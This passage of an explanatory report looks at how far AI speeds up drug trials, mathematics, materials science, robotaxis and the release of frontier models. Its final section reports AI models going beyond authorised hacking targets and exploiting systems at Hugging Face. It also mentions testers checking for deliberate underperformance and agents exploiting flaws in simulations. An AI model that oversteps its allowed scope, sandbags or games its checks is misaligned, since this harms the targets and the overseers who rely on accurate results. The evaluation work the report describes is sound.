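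Rentosertib's Phase III trial shows how ambitious the 50% claim is. The trial should take about 37 months from first dose to main results, including 12 months to treat the last patient. To halve the total, Insilico would have to cut the other 25 months by about three quarters, to six or seven. It would have to enroll all 320 patients in about half a year, three times as fast as the Phase IIa hospitals would. In osteoporosis, where patients may need three years of follow-up, faster enrollment usually couldn't halve a trial's length.

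Industry-wide figures do not yet show that AI has saved time. Enrolment took longer in 2025 and the gaps between trials lengthened, although AI tools should shorten both. The figures may be out of date, because most drugs approved in 2025 went through much of their testing before these tools were common. The change in cancer's share of trials also hides any small improvement.

Teslo expects such tools to help only slightly unless the rules change too. Software can draft an application overnight, but a hospital's lawyers may still take months to agree on a contract. The FDA is testing one such rule change. In 2026 it started two trials that report results to the agency as they come in and planned a larger pilot for the summer, according to Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026). If reviewers already know the data when a trial ends, the company may be able to start the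 next one sooner.

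## Where AI speeds up research and where physical experiments limit it

AI speeds up research most in fields where people can check results quickly. A computer can check a mathematical proof in hours, but a chemist may need weeks to make and identify a predicted compound, and an engineer may need years to learn whether an alloy lasts. In the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect AI to advance some sciences much faster than others for this reason. They argue that as ideas come to take almost no effort to produce, the backlog shifts to laboratory experiments.

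### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Lean's users certified it as correct the next day.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains what they checked. The code had to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself rather than a similar statement. Experts had already written and vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines. Several proof checkers, which different programmers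 had written in different languages, then accepted the proof.

Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic posted a version with only about 76,000 lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports running it through six checkers at the University of Waterloo in five hours.

Checking used to be slow even in mathematics, but AI has sped it up along with the search for proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Referees worked on it for about four years and still could not be completely certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check it, which took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had rewritten the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in this way in 11 days (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians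 should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

A person still has to read the Lean statement to check that it matches the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but are false, because they allow all the numbers to be zero. When OpenAI released hundreds of new results in October 2026, about 290 came with Lean code, but in around 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to check by comparison.

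Proof checkers can have bugs, and Lean's developers had to deal with some in August 2026. They have since added a checker that comes with a proof of consistency. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. Rubinstein's draft explanation of the Riemann proof was 265 pages long on 22 November but still relied on 13 assumptions it did not prove in ordinary mathematical language. Practical use may take longer still. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, but he expects some once people understand the ideas (Aaronson, 2026, in *The Mathocalypse*).

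Researchers can be sure of a result within days of finding it if they can check it without a physical test and can state exactly what they wanted. Software partly meets these conditions. A computer can run thousands of tests on a new program in minutes, but the tests cover only what somebody thought to specify.

### Laboratory work

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much faster AI could make biomedical research. It divides a project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results. Only one task, running the experiment, is physical. The paper also collects 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications.

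Most of the reported speed-ups were either below 3x or very large, above 10x for physical tasks and above 50x for cognitive ones. Based on the low group, the paper assumes that AI could already speed up both kinds of work by 2x. Based on the high group, it assumes that future AI might speed up physical tasks by 25x and cognitive tasks by 100x. As in Amdahl's law, the speed-up applies only to the part of the work that can be compressed.

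They applied these factors to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work. Three of the physical months are spent waiting for processes that no machine can speed up, such as cell growth.

| Speed-up of cognitive work | Speed-up of physical work | Project length in months | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
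| 100 | None | 12.2 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 25 | 3.6 | 10 |

The three months of waiting make up 8% of the project without AI and 83% of it in the last row. The speed-up depends heavily on how long this wait is. If waiting on biology took nine of the 12 physical months instead of three, the same AI would cut the project only to 9.4 months, a 3.8-fold speed-up.

The factors of 25 and 100 are guesses based on favourable cases, some of which come from companies with a product to sell. Several of these cases also measure how many experiments a machine can do, not how quickly it does each one. In one case, a robot ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a person who needs half a day for each. The robot ran up to 16 experiments at a time. If all 16 places were always full, each batch took about 4.5 hours, roughly as long as a chemist needs for a single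 experiment. The robot was faster overall because it ran experiments side by side and worked through the night. This helps a lot in a search through hundreds of recipes, but not much when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

The estimate of 2 for current AI is probably out of date for cognitive work, given what AI has since done in mathematics.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers whether the future speed-ups would be possible on projects they had led, which had taken an average of six years. All seven who answered about designing experiments thought a 100-fold speed-up was too high, and seven of the eight said the same about coming up with hypotheses. For running experiments, seven of the eight thought even a 25-fold speed-up was too high. The researchers were more open to large speed-ups in paperwork. Half found a 100-fold speed-up plausible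 for writing papers, and four of seven found it plausible for ethics approval.

The eight biologists consulted in 2025 are a very small sample, and they had no special knowledge of how good AI would become at forming hypotheses. Their doubts that AI can speed up experiments deserve more weight, because they know which steps take time. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people "simply take[s] a definite time".

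Cells divide at a limited rate, and animals and tumours take time to grow. Automated laboratories are expensive, and researchers who use one remotely find it hard to fix an experiment that goes wrong. Scientists seldom publish their failures, so AI models lack data on them. People will probably still have to choose the goals, judge the ethics and check the quality of the work. All eight researchers expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to limit research at least moderately.

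Institutions could choose to remove some of these delays. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, though each reviewer spent only about six hours per round.

### Predicted crystals and the A-Lab

In materials research, AI has made prediction far faster than testing. In November 2023, Google DeepMind published results from GNoME, an AI system that predicted 2.2 million new stable crystals. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms have less energy in that arrangement than in any mixture of competing compounds. GNoME used neural networks to select promising arrangements and a standard quantum-mechanical method, density functional theory, to calculate their energy. When the results came out, laboratories had made only several hundred of the predicted crystals, according to *From prediction to realization*.

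*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a critique by the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who found little evidence that GNoME's compounds were new, credible and useful. DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the hundreds of crystals that other scientists had made. Those crystals are good evidence that GNoME's predictions can be right, but because the scientists made them independently, the crystals are not evidence that GNoME helped anyone get to a material sooner.

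The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was built to help synthesis keep up with prediction. Its software took targets from the Materials Project, a database of known and predicted compounds, and checked them against DeepMind's predictions. Models trained on published papers suggested recipes. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured the product's X-ray scattering pattern, which depends on how its atoms are arranged. An algorithm compared the pattern with the one expected for the target and, if the attempt had failed, suggested a better recipe. In 2023 the team reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

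Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalyzed the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Their main objection concerned disorder. Each element in a predicted crystal has its own fixed positions, but in a real crystal two similar elements often share the same positions at random, and the result may be an alloy chemists already know. The ordered and disordered versions can have almost identical X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and blamed automated analysis that was not yet reliable.

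The A-Lab's team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, replied in 2026 with *Author Correction*, explaining that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. After analysing the other 40 by hand, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. They still count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and Leeman and colleagues do not, so much of the remaining dispute is about definitions. On either view, the robots could find a working recipe for many compounds without a chemist's help, but the claim that they had discovered dozens of materials did not hold up.

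The robots made the samples in 17 days, but scientists took more than two years to settle what most of them were. Lean users certified a far more complicated result in one day because they had an agreed statement and a reliable machine to check the result against it.

A newer experiment at the University of Florida used a stricter standard. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, 2026) chose 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable and tried to make them by melting the elements together with an electric arc. Three formed a predicted structure and had never appeared in the literature. A fourth formed a previously unreported structure that differed from the predicted one. Ten came out disordered, and many of the others separated into a mixture of compounds.

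Some of the failed attempts might have worked with a slower method than arc melting. Success also depends on the choice of targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a single, well-understood chemical family, and another team that made none of 15. Better screening could avoid many wasted attempts. A model that estimates disorder from a compound's ingredients alone gives nine of the ten disordered compounds a more than 50% chance of being disordered.

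### From a new compound to a usable material

Making a compound shows only that it can exist. The Florida team's TiPt₅Si is about 93% platinum by weight, so it would be too expensive for most products even if it had remarkable properties. The A-Lab identified its powders by their X-ray patterns and did not test whether they would work well in a battery or make a strong bolt.

Qualifying a material comes even later and takes far more work. For Alloy 617, it took about 12 years. Robots could prepare and break test samples around the clock, but creep tests would still take years.

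Automated laboratories have done best at improving recipes for things that chemists already know how to make. RoboChem, a system that runs reactions in flowing liquids, can find good reaction conditions for 10 to 20 molecules in a week, which would take a student several months (*Materials Informatics*, 2026). Xu and colleagues describe Rainbow, a group of robots that carried out 3,648 syntheses in a search for better light-emitting nanocrystals. Making solids that need high temperatures or several processing steps is harder to automate (*Generative design of inorganic materials*, 2026). In September 2026 the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology announced a new laboratory that can make and test thousands of variants of materials for solar cells and other devices (*Automated Lab Speeds Up Material Development*).

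Evidence of sales is much harder to find. The laboratories mostly publish counts of experiments and improved recipes, and a company that sold a material developed this way might not say so. It is also too early to expect much, because the A-Lab published its first results in 2023 and only the fastest new materials reach the market within three years.

### Replacing experiments with simulation

Hebenstreit and colleagues did not include in their estimates the possibility that a simulation might replace the experiment altogether, because its effect is so hard to predict. If a computer could calculate how a cell or an alloy would behave, the three months of waiting in their example would shrink too.

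Before anyone can rely on a simulation, its results have to match real measurements. Its developers should not have used these measurements to build it, because a model can fit the data used to build it perfectly and still be wrong about everything else. The measurements should also cover the conditions in which people plan to use the simulation.

In 2020, a competition tested AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, on proteins whose shapes laboratories had recently worked out but not yet published. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as the experiments. Biologists now often use a prediction where they would once have needed months of laboratory work. But AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring.

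Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, because the United States has not exploded one since 1992. Its weapons laboratories assess the ageing stockpile with simulations and non-nuclear experiments, and they can compare the simulations with records of more than 1,000 earlier explosions. Aircraft makers can similarly compare their strength calculations for a wing with test results from one they have already broken, if the two wings closely resemble each other.

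In all these cases, somebody had already done the physical tests. For a slow property of a new material, the data needed to validate a simulation can take as long to collect as the test it is meant to replace. Engineers could check a model of creep against old records for other alloys, some of them decades long, but they could trust it for a new alloy only if they had good reason to think the new alloy would fail in the same way as the old ones.

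Tomašev and colleagues argue that simulations should filter candidates for experiments, not replace the experiments. They warn that AI agents are especially good at finding solutions that exploit flaws in a simulation. An agent that searches millions of designs for the highest simulated score will tend to pick designs that the simulation overrates.

Even without this problem, a good filter lets through many bad candidates when good ones are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 candidate materials would work, and that a simulation correctly classifies 99% of both the good and the bad ones. It passes 99 good candidates and 999 bad ones, so only 9% of those that reach the laboratory work. The simulation still cuts the number of physical tests from 100,000 to 1,098.

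AI is also making simulations easier to run. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that carry out complex simulations from start to finish. At the accuracy in the example, simulating ten times as many candidates would send ten times as many to the laboratory. If 0.1% of bad candidates passed instead of 1%, only about 200 of the original 100,000 would need testing, and half of those would work. Developers can make the simulation that accurate only by comparing it with more experiments.

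## Self-driving cars from the DARPA challenges to robotaxis

The lag for self-driving cars has been about as long as for a drug, although the hardest part to build was software. A car drove itself 132 miles across the Mojave Desert in 2005, but the public could not hail a taxi with nobody at the wheel until 2020. In late 2026 these robotaxis were common in several American and Chinese cities, but they drove only about one in every 10,000 miles that Americans travel by road.

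### From the desert to Phoenix

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held its first race for driverless vehicles in March 2004. The course was 142 miles long, and the best vehicle got stuck after about seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course, and a team from Stanford University won. For the last race, in November 2007, DARPA built a mock town on a closed air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other cars. Six finished, and a team from Carnegie Mellon University won.

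Google started a self-driving car project in 2009 with engineers from both winning teams. Its cars were soon driving long distances on public roads with a person ready to take over, and people in the industry began making ambitious promises. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. General Motors planned a large robotaxi service for 2019. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

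A blind man rode alone in a Google self-driving car in Austin in 2015. In 2017 the project, by then a company called Waymo, began testing near Phoenix without anyone in the driver's seat. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020, 11 years after the project began and 16 years after the first DARPA race.

### The end of Cruise

General Motors' Cruise was Waymo's main American rival. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. The Cruise car's software did not detect that she was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

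California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise stopped all its driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding robotaxis that December, after spending more than $10 billion.

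Waymo kept growing in the same city under the same rules. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo reached its 14th city in September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company does not publish the size of its fleet in each city, but Bloomberg's estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles (reproduced in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In California alone, Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That is about 24 rides a day for each car there.

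Tesla is much smaller than Waymo but growing fast. Its driverless miles rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In early December the company announced ten million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not tell whether that included miles with a human supervisor (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). By late November, Tesla had registered 1,107 of its two-seat Cybercabs in Texas, and riders had spotted 518 of them (Hale 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Nationally, Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla in October (Lambert 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

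China's largest operator, Baidu's Apollo Go, reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, matching Waymo's number from six months earlier. Its Chinese rival Pony.ai had more than 1,100 robotaxis at the end of 2025.

### How many miles it takes to prove a car is safe

Road crashes in the United States kill about one person per 100 million miles driven, so a company can drive its cars a very long way without learning whether they are more or less deadly than human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles it would take to find out.

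Suppose that a car causes or suffers deaths at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then about e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than a human driver, the company has to drive so far that a car with the human death rate would have had only a 5% chance of getting there without a death. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*.

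The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes *n* about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

Measuring the rate of more common events takes far fewer miles, because *r* is larger. Proving that a car is better takes much longer than proving it is no worse, unless the car is far better.

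| Event | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one to show the car is no worse | Miles to show that a car 20% better is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column allows for some events during testing and gives the company an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Larger effects are easier to detect, as in event-driven drug trials, so by the same formula a car that halved the death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

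Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling rides. They were right, and no developer waited for such proof. Waymo had been carrying the public for more than two years when it reached its first million driverless miles in January 2023. It had judged the cars ready based on supervised driving, simulation and closed-track tests. In one study, its engineers simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

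### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same areas. The human rates come from police records and leave out motorways, and Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The intervals below are calculated from the crash counts, assuming the human rates are exact.

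| Crashes with | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo has an interest in these results, but an independent study largely supports them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. They read the crash reports that robotaxi companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its rate was 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers,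 as Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo itself had found.

The results differed a lot between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher than the human one. Waymo puts its reduction in injury crashes at 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, though its cars have similar injury rates in both. The gap comes almost entirely from the human rates, which are 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so any error in the human benchmark matters a great deal.

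One such error could come from unreported crashes. Waymo adjusts its estimate of human drivers' injury crash rate upward, on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, its estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Empty cars are a bigger problem, because nobody inside an empty robotaxi can get hurt, while a human-driven car always has a driver in it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes had no passenger. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 44% when the driverless car had a passenger and 66% when a human was driving. If all of Waymo's crashes had been as harmful as those with passengers, its injury rate would be about 1.6 times as high and the reduction would fall to 72%. Also dropping the correction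 for unreported crashes would lower it to 59%. That estimate is probably too low, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which they went off fell by 82% too.

Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone, far too low a bar for Waymo. Waymo may also benefit from having newer cars than most drivers, but when the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared its injury claims over 25 million miles with those for recent human-driven models, it still found 90% fewer. An American insurers' group wants more data on claims and repair costs before its members price driverless miles differently, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

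None of this evidence covers driving in snow, and hardly any covers motorways. It also covers only Waymo, because no other American operator, including Tesla, publishes enough about its mileage for anyone to work out how often its cars crash.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo almost certainly passed 275 million miles in July 2026. It ended June less than four million miles short, and it had been driving more than four million a week at the time of an earlier update (Waymo). But the 2016 threshold is for miles without a death, and at least two people had died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed the rider.

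Human drivers seem to have been mainly to blame for both deaths, but excluding those deaths would be unfair because the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also includes deaths that someone else caused. With two deaths, the distance needed to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers rises from 275 million miles to about 578 million. At four million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027 if there were no more deaths.

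Two deaths in 271 million miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than a tenth of the national average to more than twice that average. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not yet driven enough miles.

The serious-injury figures are better evidence. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had three crashes involving a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Fatal crashes have much the same causes as crashes that seriously injure people, so it would be surprising if the cars prevented nearly all the serious-injury crashes but few of the fatal ones.

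### Rare situations

Developers spent most of the years before 2020 on situations that drivers seldom meet. Google's cars could already handle ordinary traffic around 2010, but a driverless car also has to cope with a mattress on the road or a police officer waving it through a red light.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, and a driver meets each one every ten million miles on average. A car then meets one of them about every 10,000 miles, or roughly once a year. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles by themselves from 2009 to 2015, as Kalra and Paddock reported, and over that distance they would have met only about 120 of the 1,000 kinds. Waymo's fleet, at four million miles a week, would meet each kind every two or three weeks on average. Companies therefore learn slowly from small test fleets, however good their engineers are, and they can't safely run large fleets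 until the cars are already good.

Simulation helps because engineers can replay a strange event thousands of times with small changes, but they have to think of the event first. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The software kept reclassifying her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. A safety driver was at the wheel but not watching the road. Uber sold its self-driving business two years later.

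Waymo could launch before its cars could handle every rare situation because they can get advice from a person in a control centre, and they drive only in places and weather that the company has chosen. But every car runs the same software, so many may need help at once. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymos stopped at junctions to wait for confirmation from staff, and the company had to suspend the service. The same month, it recalled its software after cars in Austin had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Waymo could correct its whole fleet with one update, whereas human drivers have to learn individually.

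### How much time permits added

California requires robotaxi companies to get permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a car may drive without a person at the wheel, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Each grants its permits in steps. Waymo asked the commission in December 2022 for permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and got it in August 2023. It could give free rides while it waited, so the eight-month wait reduced its revenue more than its experience.

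The delay before that is hard to blame on permits. Waymo received California's first permit for driverless testing in October 2018 but did not start carrying even its own employees without a driver in San Francisco until March 2022.

Arizona and Texas had much lighter rules than California. Arizona asked companies to certify in writing that their cars met its requirements, and Texas did not require a state permit until a 2025 law introduced one. If permits had been the main obstacle, Waymo should have opened in both states first. According to IIHS, it started in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, so it opened in two California cities before Austin. This is a rough test, because the order also reflects where Waymo expected the most customers.

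Cruise waited about seven months for California's permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, which it received in June 2022. By comparison, the services it announced in Phoenix and Austin later that year both opened about three months after the announcement.

Tesla's experience in Texas supports the same conclusion as Waymo's. The company opened its Austin service in June 2025 with an employee in each car to watch the software. State law did not require this, but Tesla was not yet confident in the software. Fourteen months later, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that the fleet appeared to be running without these employees.

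Federal rules have mattered mainly for new kinds of vehicle. The government does not approve driving software before companies use it, but its safety standards assume that a car has a steering wheel and pedals, and it can exempt only 2,500 vehicles per maker each year. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to make exemptions easier, as RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* described, but the bill never became law. In 2024 General Motors gave up on a Cruise vehicle without a steering wheel, partly because of these rules. Waymo avoided the problem by adapting ordinary cars.

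Chinese cities grant permits in stages, first for cars with a safety driver, then for cars with a supervisor in another seat or a control centre, and finally for paid rides with no staff in the car. Baidu got its first permits for paid rides without staff in the car in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, two months after Cruise got its permit in San Francisco. National guidelines from 2023 require at least one remote supervisor for every three driverless taxis. This rule raises the cost of a large fleet but would not have delayed a small one.

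Permits therefore seem to have delayed the launch in an American city by months, or perhaps a year in California, while 11 years passed between the start of Google's project and the first public service. They can matter much more where officials refuse to grant them. In 2025 New York City let Waymo test its cars only with a person behind the wheel, and no improvement in the software could remove that restriction.

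Delays also do more harm once the cars work. Waymo estimated that, at four million miles a week, it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. In a 2017 modelling study, RAND researchers found that allowing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting for much safer ones.

### Vehicles and maps

The spinning laser sensor on the roof of an early Google car cost about $75,000. In 2021 Waymo's chief executive said a fully equipped car cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which suggests a price well above $100,000. In 2024 Baidu introduced a robotaxi that cost about $28,000.

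Expensive cars limit how fast a fleet can grow, but they did not delay the first fleet. At $180,000 each, 3,600 cars would cost about $650 million, a small fraction of what General Motors spent on Cruise without building a large fleet. Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, which also raises the cost of each ride.

Waymo makes a detailed map of each city before it starts a service there. Mapping takes time, but far less than it took to make the software work. The company needed about two years to expand from Phoenix to San Francisco, whereas in September 2026 it started in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the same time. Six weeks later it opened the service in San Diego and Tampa to everyone, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

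### Which lessons apply to other AI

Delivery drones and household robots are likely to face similar delays, because they also have to handle rare situations and their mistakes can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. The Cruise accident showed how quickly such a mistake can close even a company whose cars had driven millions of miles.

Evidence accumulates much faster for software that works only on a computer. By the same formula, showing that a serious error happens in fewer than one in a million tasks takes about three million tasks without one. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would complete that many in about 45 minutes. Waymo's fleet, at four million miles a week, takes more than a year to drive 275 million miles.

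But somebody has to notice the errors, and while a crash is obvious, a wrong medical answer or a hidden flaw in a program may not come to light for months. Testing also takes longer when a single failure could do enormous harm, because even one failure in a million tasks may be too many. To rule out a catastrophe rate of one in a billion tasks, a developer would need three billion tasks without a failure, and it could hardly run them on the real power grid or banking system.

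## How AI models are tested and released

OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023. Few frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time) are known to have had a longer gap between training and release. Outside testers had only days with some later models before they went on sale, while a typical drug takes more than eight years to get from its first human test to approval.

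### From the end of training to release

A model first learns to predict text, which takes up most of the training. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Testing begins during this second stage, and the developer may change the model in response to the results.

Some tests measure what the model can do, including tasks its developer doesn't want it used for. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports how OpenAI's model performed on real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

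Developers compare such results with thresholds they set in advance. OpenAI's highest rating for hacking ability is "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model and that it had expanded the testing of its safeguards.

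Testers also try to get the model to help with something harmful, which the industry calls red-teaming. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to do this for GPT-4. Other tests check whether a model stays within its instructions. OpenAI built one of these after other OpenAI models had exploited systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. But a model that never failed in 100 attempts, for example, could still have a true failure rate of 3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

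Governments and nonprofits also test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation founded in 2023, says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. METR, an American nonprofit, evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025. It used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and it asked OpenAI a list of questions to check that the results were not misleading (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*).

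The developer then adds safeguards outside the model. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Release may also take several days. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-6 Astra first to some organisations and then to its paying users.

### How long testing takes

Companies seldom publish the date when a model finished training, so the documented periods start and end at different points. The figures for GPT-4o and o3 come from the Washington Post and the Financial Times.

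| Model | Count starts | Count ends | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of main training, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | 7 months |
| First version of Claude | End of training, summer 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | 7 to 9 months |
| GPT-4o | Start of final risk tests, spring 2024 | End of those tests | About 1 week |
| o3 | Some outside testers get access, April 2025 | Public release, April 2025 | Less than 1 week planned |
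| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Restricted release, April 2026 | General release of Fable 5, June 2026 | Less than 3 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Start of AISI's hardest hacking test, 10 November 2026 | Public release, mid-November 2026 | About 1 week |

The first two rows include further training as well as tests, while the rows for GPT-4o and o3 cover only part of the testing, so the table exaggerates the fall in time. But the time probably did shrink between 2023 and 2025. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of the testers said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

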